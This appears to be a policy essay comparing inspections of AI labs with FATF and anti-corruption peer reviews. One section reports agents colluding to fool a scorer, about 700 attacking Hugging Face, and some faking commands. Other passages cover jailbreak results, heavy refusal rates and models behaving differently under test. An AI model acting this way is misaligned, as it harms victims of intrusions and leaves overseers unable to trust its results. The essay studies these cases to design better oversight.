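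Anthropic put OpenAI's models into simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations. According to VentureBeat, the models that reason before answering generally did well, and o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini against some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong.

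Both companies had reasons to make the other look bad, yet Anthropic reported that a competitor's model had beaten its own. It probably helped that both published at the same time and that no release depended on the results. Using a rival's tests also makes sense because, as Anthropic pointed out, nobody can think of every useful scenario alone.

But the exercise covered only the models, so neither company could see how the other trained them, when its staff first used them, or what it did when a test went badly. Of the core issues in the draft AI outcome, this kind of access could help with only one, whether another team finds something that the developer missed. The companies have since replaced all of these models, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

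Commercial rivalry complicated even this limited access. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The exercise remains the best-documented test of one frontier developer's models by another.

### What evaluators may see and publish

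At first, third parties mostly got access to documents. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic sent METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risks from its models, then answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report, with an appendix showing what changed after the two sides talked. It said it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

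In METR's pilot in early 2026, four companies went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The chain of thought is some of the most useful evidence an evaluator can get, because a model may write down a plan there that its final answer conceals.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR is the most generous so far. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes its main terms. The six METR staff get internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.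 Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

These redaction rights are much narrower than those for METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may explain the difference. METR's next reports should show whether the October terms allow it to publish more evidence.

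The November report also shows how much a broad right to redact can keep from readers. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

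OpenAI's agreements from November are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of OpenAI's four assessors. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating, but says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
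| People and time | Six staff, from October 2026 | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI must approve each person |
| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, old transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results about internal-only models |
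| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays it no fee. Transluce can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The two sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access.

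The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another such model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.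 Nightingale's founder told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI said assessors had a process for getting official statements about things they had learned informally.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly credits OpenAI with voluntarily admitting evaluators and choosing credible partners, but notes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman pledged in September. The programme also reverses FATF's rule that a country's grade suffers when it withholds evidence. If OpenAI withholds evidence, Transluce can say less about the company, and the public gets a note explaining why.

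### What METR could establish after an incident

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a better test of outside access, because something had already gone wrong and OpenAI had records of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. Their agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

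OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of other agents. One began leaving messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Many of them had exercises that a mistake in the test had made impossible to solve. They worked together to fool the automated scorer.

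Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. They didn't use them, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model themselves because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access.

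Any inspector could copy the way METR checked whether it had the full record. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted in a draft that this set had gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for the message board's address. METR then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. To hide an agent, a company would have had to remove it from both the transcripts and the message board without leaving a mismatch.

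The agreement left out much of what a supervisor would want to know. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used similar message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both episodes were out of scope. So were the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its repairs. The report therefore explains in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Critics of these terms would prefer something like the American agency that investigates plane crashes, which sets its own scope and can compel evidence.

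The investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team took some time to notice. Agents running the same model had taken part in the incident. METR saw no sign that its AI analysts lied, but it couldn't rule it out. It also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had faked, all of them small experiments.

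OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report, and for commercial reasons it limited that report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its judgement in drafting and editing, though not its main conclusions. An inspector who needs an invitation faces this pressure even without fearing retaliation from a rival. METR deserves credit for disclosing the worry, but a legal right of entry would remove most of the pressure.

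### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell a report like this one from a review of documents, since both can reach the same reassuring conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor can say | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended for frontier AI generally |
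| 2 | How the company as a whole manages its risks, using more non-public information and trusting fewer of its statements | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | As level 2, with fewer assumptions and a fuller view of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic would be at level 1, since each side studied only the other's models. METR's August investigation doesn't fit neatly into any level. Its evidence was far deeper than level 1 requires, but the investigation covered one incident over a few weeks and left out how OpenAI manages its risks. A level would therefore be misleading without a statement of scope, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give both.

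They also want findings to expire, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. If Transluce concludes in January that OpenAI's tests detect deception well, and OpenAI replaces the tests in February, readers should no longer rely on that conclusion. Auditors could review governance on a fixed schedule and repeat the rest of the audit after a new release or a serious incident.

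When companies won't let evidence leave their premises, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse material too sensitive for any outsider to read, and give the auditors only a summary. METR's difficulties with its own AI analysts suggest that the AI method needs much more work, especially if the audited company supplies the AI.

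### Why a rival's inspectors would face more obstacles

The obstacles to access are trade secrets, competition law, security, dangerous information, and models that behave differently when they are being tested. Some of these matter far more when the inspector works for a competitor.

Trade secrets are the clearest case. In late November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on its research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the missing material could accelerate other AI developers, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying the refusal reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety.

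White's reason is a weak one for refusing Byrne, because a committee that kept the report confidential would not speed up anybody's research. It is a strong reason for refusing a rival's inspector, because just reading the report would be enough to speed up the rival's research. A nondisclosure agreement would not help much, since an engineer who learns that an unusual training method worked at another lab can't forget it when deciding what to try next. OpenAI says its protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods, but an inspector on loan from a competitor goes straight back to work there.

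FATF's assessors rarely have this problem. If a Belgian official sees a well-designed company register in Denmark and copies it, both countries gain, and FATF's procedures list spreading good practice among its aims. Labs would also benefit from copying each other's safeguards, but evidence about safety is often evidence about capability too. For example, a record of how testers drew out a model's full abilities also shows how to get more out of a model.

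Competition law is also mainly a problem for rivals. American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and swapping sensitive plans can itself be illegal or serve as evidence of such an agreement. Suppose lab A's inspector learns that lab B will release a model in March, and A then delays its own February release. A may have delayed out of caution, but an investigator would see a company that learned its competitor's plans and then held back a product. The legal risk would be greatest if the labs agreed to slow down together, which may be when the public would most want them to cooperate.

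An outside evaluator can learn B's release date without having a product of its own to delay. The evaluator would still have to keep each lab's plans from the others, because companies can collude through a go-between. Labs that wanted to inspect each other could use the US Justice Department's procedure for requesting an opinion in advance. A law that required the inspections would protect the labs better.

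Nonprofits and rival labs are more evenly matched on security. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending. A frontier developer can probably afford stronger defences than a nonprofit, so a rival might store another lab's files more safely, but the rival's own staff would then be the main threat. Keeping the files at the audited lab avoids both risks, which is why OpenAI wants its assessors to work in a secure environment on its premises. Companies can also use security as a pretext. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest,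 and outsiders would struggle to tell if it rejected someone for being too critical.

Only one obstacle, dangerous information, might be smaller for a rival lab. To test whether a model would help someone build weapons, inspectors need a version that doesn't refuse, and their notes may amount to instructions. A frontier developer already has such models and specialists used to handling the results, while a small evaluator may have to hire and vet specialists first. The information is dangerous whoever reads it, though, so fewer inspectors should see it in either case.

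Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation affects its behaviour, so a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test. Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether a company has made its model safe or has just trained it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

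Inspectors can get around part of this problem by reading records of the work models did for the company's staff. These records are more informative than another test because the model had less reason to think it was being graded. But they also contain the company's code, research plans and failed experiments. A third party might be allowed to read them under strict conditions, as METR was with the transcripts at OpenAI. Labs are unlikely to show them to a competitor, so a rival's inspectors would have to depend on tests, which are the evidence a model can most easily distort.

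Rivals could still do the work that doesn't require access to each other's secrets. They can test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they are well placed to think of tests that the developer overlooked. For unreleased models, they could give their tests to the third-party team working inside the developer. For example, METR could run a test written by Anthropic on an internal OpenAI model, without showing OpenAI the questions in advance or telling Anthropic the score.

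## Settling the findings and publishing them

After inspectors have seen the evidence, they still have to agree on a report and a set of grades, and the inspected party will want both to be more favorable. FATF lets a country argue at almost every stage but gives it little power to decide the outcome. The country's best chance of a better result comes at the end, when officials from other governments can overrule the assessors.

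### From the last day of the visit to publication

The assessors settle provisional grades in the last two or three days of the visit and give officials a written summary of their main findings at the closing meeting. Under its October 2024 procedures, FATF then allows at least 29 weeks before the plenary debates the report.

| Weeks before the plenary | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 to 24 | Assessors write the first draft, with grades and a list of the most important fixes |
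| 24 to 20 | The country comments |
| 20 to 16 | Assessors revise the draft |
| 16 to 13 | Outside reviewers read the second draft, and the country comments again |
| 13 to 9 | Assessors and officials work through the comments, then meet for a day and a half |
| 6 | All members receive the draft and have two weeks to comment |
| 2 | Members receive a short list of disputed issues |
| 0 | The plenary debates the report, usually for three or four hours |

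The assessors send the country each of the first two drafts with notes explaining how they used its information, what they left out and why, and which points they won't change. The outside reviewers can't alter the report, but the assessors must answer their substantive comments. Members receive the reviewers' and the country's comments before the debate, so they can check a government's complaint of unfair treatment against a detailed written record.

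A full report has 51 grades, 40 for the Recommendations and 11 for results, and the plenary has time to discuss only a few. The co-chairs of FATF's evaluations working group usually pick five issues and never more than seven. They consult the country and the assessors, and consider which issues the country most wants to discuss. A country will put forward the grades it finds too low, so another delegation has to raise any that are too high.

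The working group debates the list first, and the plenary takes up whatever remains unsettled. The assessors' version stands unless the plenary reaches a consensus to change it. A single government therefore can't force a change over others' objections, but a change can pass if nobody is willing to object.

For two weeks after the plenary, FATF's members, observers and regional bodies can report a serious flaw, such as a grade that clearly doesn't fit the analysis. At least two of them, not counting the assessed country, must raise the same concern. If nobody objects, FATF ordinarily publishes the report within six weeks of the plenary. Recent reports have had longer timetables. After its February 2026 meeting, FATF (2026) planned to publish the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in April or May. In the outcomes of its June meeting, FATF (2026) gave September or October for Canada and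 Türkiye.

An objection can hold up a report for much longer. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates many European countries, sent assessors to Latvia in November 2024. According to MONEYVAL's *70th Plenary Meeting* (2025), the report was still unpublished in December 2025 because two FATF delegations had questioned its section on confiscating criminal proceeds. Such disputes must wait for FATF's working group, which considers them around plenaries held only three times a year.

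### How grades change in the plenary

FATF's discussions are confidential, so outsiders learn little about who argued for which grade. MONEYVAL, one of the regional bodies, publishes minutes that often name the delegations on each side. FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) sets out core steps for the regional bodies too, so MONEYVAL's debates should work much like FATF's, though with different members.

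MONEYVAL's chair has a lot of discretion in deciding whether the group has reached consensus. Under the *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026), consensus doesn't require unanimity. The chair weighs how many delegations spoke, how good their arguments were and what MONEYVAL has done before. The chair steps aside when the group discusses the chair's own country.

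Two decisions on Croatia in December 2021 show how hard it is to predict the outcome of a disputed grade. According to MONEYVAL's *62nd Plenary Meeting* (2021), 14 members wanted to raise Croatia's grade for investigating terrorist financing from low to moderate. Israel, France, the UK and FATF's secretariat disagreed, but the grade went up. Fourteen members also wanted to raise Croatia's grade for freezing terrorists' money and protecting charities from abuse. Jersey and the Isle of Man joined the four opponents, and that grade stayed low.

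MONEYVAL's *68th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records that in December 2024, 18 members supported raising Guernsey's grade for understanding its risks from substantial to high, but there was no consensus. At the same meeting, MONEYVAL raised Guernsey's grade for sanctions against the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The Isle of Man then argued that consistency required raising Guernsey's grade for its similar sanctions against terrorists. Eight delegations, including Guernsey's, agreed and nobody objected, so MONEYVAL raised that grade too.

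MONEYVAL adopted nine reports at five meetings between December 2021 and December 2025. Excluding Poland's, the reports contain 88 results grades, and the minutes show that MONEYVAL raised eight of these by one step and lowered none. Croatia and Guernsey each had two grades raised. Bulgaria had one raised at MONEYVAL's *63rd Plenary Meeting* (2022), Estonia and Monaco had one each at MONEYVAL's *64th Plenary Meeting* (2023), and Bosnia and Herzegovina had one in 2024. For another of Estonia's outcomes, members changed "major improvements" to "moderate improvements" in the text, which matches the definition of a higher grade. At least five other attempts to raise a grade failed.

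If the assessors made mistakes equally often in both directions and the plenary simply corrected them, the chance that all eight changes would go upward would be one half to the power of eight, or 1 in 256. Changes to the same report aren't independent, so this figure overstates the evidence for an upward bias. But the bias is probably real, and it could arise without favours, because countries appeal against harsh grades but not generous ones.

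Some members also appear to have supported each other. The minutes name the supporters of a higher results grade eight times in debates on other countries' reports in 2021 and 2022, and Poland was among them each time. Its own report was on the agenda at the December 2021 meeting. In December 2022, MONEYVAL considered Estonia and Monaco at the same meeting. Monaco backed a better grade for Estonia on the first day, and Estonia backed one for Monaco on the second. The UK was among the opponents in all five of these debates where the minutes name any. FATF evaluates the UK, so the UK had less need of other members' support, although MONEYVAL does evaluate three British Crown Dependencies.

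This is only suggestive. Poland also supplied the chair, yet three of the eight upgrades it backed failed. Delegations usually gave reasons. They often argued that other countries had received better grades for similar systems, and making grades consistent is part of the plenary's job. The upgrades also didn't prevent closer monitoring of Croatia, Bulgaria and Monaco, which were all on FATF's grey list by December 2024.

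Consistency can also lower a grade. In its 2022 review of Moldova's progress, MONEYVAL gave the country the lowest technical grade for cryptocurrency rules, below the one its reviewers had proposed. Albania had objected that it had received the proposed grade itself even though it already had a law. MONEYVAL also lowered technical grades for Monaco and Serbia when it debated their reports. A delegation can point to a missing law without seeming hostile, while a complaint about poor results is more of an accusation. Germany, Israel and France doubted Liechtenstein's grade for understanding its risks, but Israel and France chose not to press the point.

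MONEYVAL's own comparison in 2022 found that its members scored slightly above the average of the other regional bodies on results. Its members may have better systems, or its plenaries may be more lenient. The evidence on political influence is limited to a few meetings of one regional body, and minutes don't record any promises delegations made to each other beforehand.

Countries with few allies may have the opposite problem. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024), a paper on the website of a conference run by the Bahamian central bank, finds that mutual evaluations appear biased against small island states and countries with non-white, particularly Black, majorities. The finding concerns finished reports, so it can't show whether the gap comes from the assessors, the plenary or the standard itself. Weaker institutions in those countries could explain part of it. But a plenary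 that corrects harsh grades mainly for countries with many allies would widen such a gap.

### Three anti-corruption reviews that chose differently

Governments also review each other's efforts against corruption. The OECD Working Group on Bribery checks whether countries enforce a 1997 treaty against bribing foreign officials. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, examines subjects such as party funding and the integrity of judges. The UN reviews how countries carry out its Convention against Corruption, which nearly every country has joined. The three give the reviewed country very different amounts of control.

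| | OECD Working Group | GRECO | UN review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two member countries lead each review | Experts whom member states nominate | Two countries drawn by lot, one from the same region |
| Final text | The group adopts it, and the reviewed country can't block it | The plenary adopts it | The reviewers and the reviewed country must agree on it |
| Publication | Full report, without the country's consent | Full report, traditionally once the country consents | Summary only, unless the country releases the rest |
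| Civil society | Reviewers meet companies, lawyers, journalists and campaign groups | Reviewers meet campaign groups and journalists | Largely the country's choice |

The UN has the best safeguards against reviewers trading favours. The draw makes it hard to know who will review whom, and two states may not review each other. A country can ask for a new draw, normally no more than twice. But the UN loses much of this benefit because the reviewers must agree on the text with the government they are reviewing. They award no grades, and most readers see only a summary. In return, almost every government takes part, including many that would never accept the OECD's terms.

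GRECO's consent rule has worked better than one might expect because most members agree to publish, so a refusal attracts attention. Belarus withheld its reports for years, and in 2019 GRECO publicly declared it non-compliant, but outsiders still couldn't read the reports to see what was wrong. GRECO also has trouble getting members to act on its recommendations, although it checks whether they have done so and publishes follow-up reports. Progress has generally been slowest on rules for members of parliament, who would have to vote for restrictions on themselves.

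The OECD group has the clearest success. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales by the defence company BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia. The group criticised the decision and in 2008 published a severe report on Britain's outdated bribery law. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. Britain's own law reform body had also called for change, so the group can't take all the credit. Enforcement elsewhere has been poor. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International counted only two active enforcers, the United States and Switzerland, among 47 large exporting countries. A full public report exposes a government's failure, but the government can still accept the embarrassment and change nothing.

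None of this proves which design reduces corruption the most, because bribery, like money laundering, is mostly hidden, and the three reviews cover different subjects and countries. Their publication rules are easier to judge. If publication depends on a country's consent, the countries with the worst reports have the most reason to refuse.

FATF publishes the full report without asking for consent, and it hears from outsiders before the visit. *Independent Evidence and the UK's 2027 FATF Mutual Evaluation* (2026), by the British charity Joffe Trust, describes dedicated channels for civil society and for foreign governments, both of which feed into the note that determines what assessors will focus on. Assessors normally finish a draft of that note six months before a visit, and the UK expects its visit in August 2027. A campaign group that waits until the assessors arrive will therefore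 have missed its best chance to influence what they examine.

### Who should be able to change a finding about an AI lab

Suppose inspectors give a grade of "moderate" to the lab whose biology tests missed a dangerous ability that university researchers later found. The lab replies that staff began using the model on 12 March, not 10 March, and sends the server logs. The inspectors should correct the date. The lab also argues that the researchers' method was so new that nobody could have anticipated it. This is a matter of judgement, so the inspectors should hear the argument, ask an independent specialist and decide for themselves. They should answer in writing, as FATF requires when outside reviewers comment.

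Somebody above the inspectors should still be able to correct a bad grade, because inspectors can be careless, inconsistent or hostile. But that power shouldn't go to the lab's competitors, who could trade favours or try to hold back its next model. A small panel without ties to any lab would avoid both problems. In a scheme between governments, where the members will want the final say, FATF's rule is a good starting point. The inspectors' version should stand unless the other governments reach a consensus to change it.

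The panel could counter the upward drift seen in MONEYVAL's grades by assigning one reviewer to pick the most generous-looking grade in every report and argue for lowering it. Because the role is assigned, nobody would have to volunteer to be unfriendly. If the panel changed a grade in either direction, it should publish the inspectors' original grade beside the new one and explain the change.

Deciding whether to publish who supported each change is harder. MONEYVAL's minutes let outsiders notice that Poland always took the lenient side in the named debates, but they also let Croatia see who opposed it. Members of an independent panel don't face inspection themselves, so their votes should be public. Governments that judge each other could vote in secret, which would make it harder to reward a friend or punish a critic, but outsiders could no longer spot patterns like Poland's. Publishing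 the vote count and a written summary of the arguments would be a reasonable compromise.

### Delay, redaction and the right of reply

FATF's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The 29 weeks before the plenary and six weeks after it add up to 35 weeks, or 245 days. With about 110 days between major models, the lab might have released two newer ones before the report was published. A shorter timetable could allow two weeks to draft, one for the lab's comments, one to revise and one for an outside check. Five weeks is tight, but inspectors who have been working inside the lab would already have some of the material they need. They should tell the supervisor about an urgent danger on the day they find it, without waiting for the report.

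The lab should never be able to delay the report on its own. The only good reason for delay is that publication would help someone cause harm, for instance by describing a security hole that the lab hasn't repaired. The supervisor or the panel should decide whether that danger is real. If it is, the scheme can still publish the grade on time and hold back the details. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit would work here. Late objections from other parties also need a deadline. Otherwise a report could be held up for months, as Latvia's was, while the lab keeps releasing models. When the deadline passes, the scheme could publish the report with a note that one section is in dispute.

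Most readers need the grades, the reasons for them, the dates and models covered, and a list of what the inspectors couldn't see, but not training methods, customer records or instructions for getting dangerous help from a model. The recent agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let the developers decide much of what to withhold. A permanent scheme should give that decision to someone else, and the supervisor should always receive the complete text. The published version should mark each removal and give its category, such as "security" or "trade secret". If the inspectors think a removal gives readers a different impression, they should be able to say so.

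A summary can easily mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In the biology example, a summary could accurately report that the lab ran every test its framework required but omit that outsiders found the ability within weeks. The inspectors should therefore write the summary themselves. FATF lets the assessed country review the press material, but FATF staff control the final wording.

The lab should get the last draft a few days before publication and be able to print a reply in the same document. Nobody should edit the reply, except to remove dangerous or confidential material, and the inspectors should be able to answer it briefly underneath. A length limit would stop the lab from obscuring a short finding with a long reply. The reply would not change the grade. If the lab fixes the problem later, the inspectors can add a dated note once they have checked the fix, and leave the original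 grade in place so that readers can see the original finding.

The scheme should also ask the lab to answer each finding in a fixed form, stating whether it accepts the finding, what it will change and by when. The lab could reject a finding, but it would have to give its reasons next to the evidence. The next inspection team would then have a dated list of promises to check.

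## Escalating when a member falls short

A government can ignore a bad report if nothing follows it. FATF therefore responds to poor results in steps, each more public than the last. It ties the first steps to the grades, so members don't have to vote on how strict to be with a particular country.

### From grades to the review group

Every FATF report comes with a list of the most important fixes, which FATF expects the country to make, fully or largely, within three years. How closely the country's progress is monitored depends on its grades. The thresholds below come from FATF's October 2024 procedures, which have since been amended, so anyone copying the numbers should start from the current text.

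A country with good ratings goes into regular follow-up. After three years it reports on its own progress, and nobody analyses its account of results unless it says some work is unfinished.

In enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries check a country's claims. A country enters enhanced follow-up if it receives any of the following grades: one "non-compliant", one "low", one "partially compliant" on any of six key Recommendations, five "partially compliant" on any Recommendations, or six "moderate". The six key Recommendations require a country to make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, freeze terrorists' assets, and ensure that banks check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

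FATF refers a country to its review group (ICRG) if it meets any one of these conditions:

- "partially compliant" or "non-compliant" on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- either of those grades on three or more of the six key Recommendations
- "low" or "moderate" on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two "low"
- "low" on six or more outcomes

Three invented countries show how this works. None of them has a "high" on any outcome.

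| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor technical grades, out of 40 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Of these, on the six key Recommendations | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "Low" outcomes | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| "Moderate" outcomes | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| "Substantial" outcomes | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Referred? | Yes, for the key Recommendations | No | Yes, for nine weak outcomes |

Country B has the worst results of the three but meets neither rule's threshold. It has eight weak outcomes, and one rule requires nine. It has five "lows", and the other requires six. If a "low" is worth 0 points, a "moderate" 1 and a "substantial" 2, B scores 9, C scores 11 and A scores 17. B goes into enhanced follow-up and doesn't have to report for three years, while C may have to account for its results after one.

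B is also a single grade away from referral. If any of its three "substantial" grades were "moderate", it would have nine weak outcomes. C would avoid referral if one of its two "low" grades were raised to "moderate". This gives governments a strong reason to argue over a one-step change in a grade at the plenary, where MONEYVAL's members raised eight results grades and lowered none.

Any cut-off produces borderline cases like these, so FATF also lets any delegation, including those from regional bodies, nominate a country for review based on direct knowledge. The grounds include serious risks, backsliding on reforms and a consistent failure to help foreign investigators. B's neighbours could therefore still nominate it, but they would have to accuse it openly, which C's referral does not require, and persuade the plenary to agree.

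### Which countries FATF reviews first

Referral doesn't always lead to active review. FATF gives priority to a country that meets at least one of three tests:

- it is a FATF member
- the World Bank classes it as high-income, unless it has no more than two banks
- it has more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in its economy

The other referred countries go into a pool, where their regional body checks their progress. FATF reconsiders them every year and can move one into active review at any time. Suppose country A is a lower-income country outside FATF with $4 billion in broad money, and country C has $60 billion. A would go into the pool and might never appear on a public list, while C would face active review. The income test covers small, rich financial centres, such as Monaco, that might otherwise avoid active review.

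Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries get easier terms. If one has more than $10 billion in broad money, the review group can still put it in the pool by agreeing that it poses no significant risk. If the group reviews it anyway, the country normally gets two years to improve instead of one. This is reasonable for a government with a handful of trained prosecutors, but it leaves the country's people exposed to the harm from illicit money for longer. ThePrint reports FATF's view that the least developed countries suffer most from illicit money, because corruption and tax evasion take funds from schools and hospitals.

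### From a year's notice to the black list

A country under active review first has an observation period, usually 12 months, to work through its list of fixes. A regional panel of reviewers, which FATF calls a Joint Group, then checks the results. If the country has fully or largely finished, it leaves the process without being listed. If it hasn't, the panel draws up a new plan with a deadline for each item, and FATF asks for a high-level political commitment. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the grey list.

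FATF does not ask banks to treat customers from grey-listed countries more strictly, but many banks do, and researchers have tried to measure the economic effects. FATF does intend the list to have some unpleasant consequences for countries. Its page *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes public warnings as a way to put pressure on countries that want to keep their place in the global economy.

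About a year after the political commitment, the review group considers the country's progress as a whole. If most items are overdue, or the country has stopped cooperating, FATF can call on governments to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks on customers and payments connected with that country. If a government refuses to commit to a plan, FATF can take this step immediately. If nothing improves, FATF can call for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings with the country. Countries at either step are on the black list.

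To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan and then pass a visit from a team of at least five people, normally lasting two days. The team confirms that the reforms are in place and that ministers intend to keep them. The visit can be this short because the team has followed the country throughout and has a much narrower task than the original assessors.

FATF has a separate escalation process for its own members. If a member hasn't fully or largely fixed its shortcomings when it reports after three years, FATF sends a senior mission to meet its ministers within six months. FATF can then declare publicly that the member falls short of the standards, and finally consider suspending or expelling it.

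Political influence matters more at later stages of escalation. Anyone can work out from the grades whether FATF should refer a country, but a public statement needs consensus in the plenary. Without consensus, the country's status doesn't change. Disagreement therefore helps a country that isn't yet on a list, while a country already on one can stay there because a few governments doubt its progress.

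### Monaco leaves the list and Vietnam misses its deadlines

In Monaco's case, the process worked roughly as FATF intends. MONEYVAL debated Monaco's evaluation in December 2022, and FATF put the country on the grey list in June 2024. Monaco's plan focused much more on how it handled foreign criminals' money than on its laws. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), a statement from its June plenary, Monaco sent more requests abroad to trace and seize criminal assets, and seized more suspect property at home. It also hired more staff for its financial intelligence unit, put more resources into its courts and improved its use of penalties. FATF judged the plan substantially complete and ordered a visit. It took Monaco off the list on 30 October 2026.

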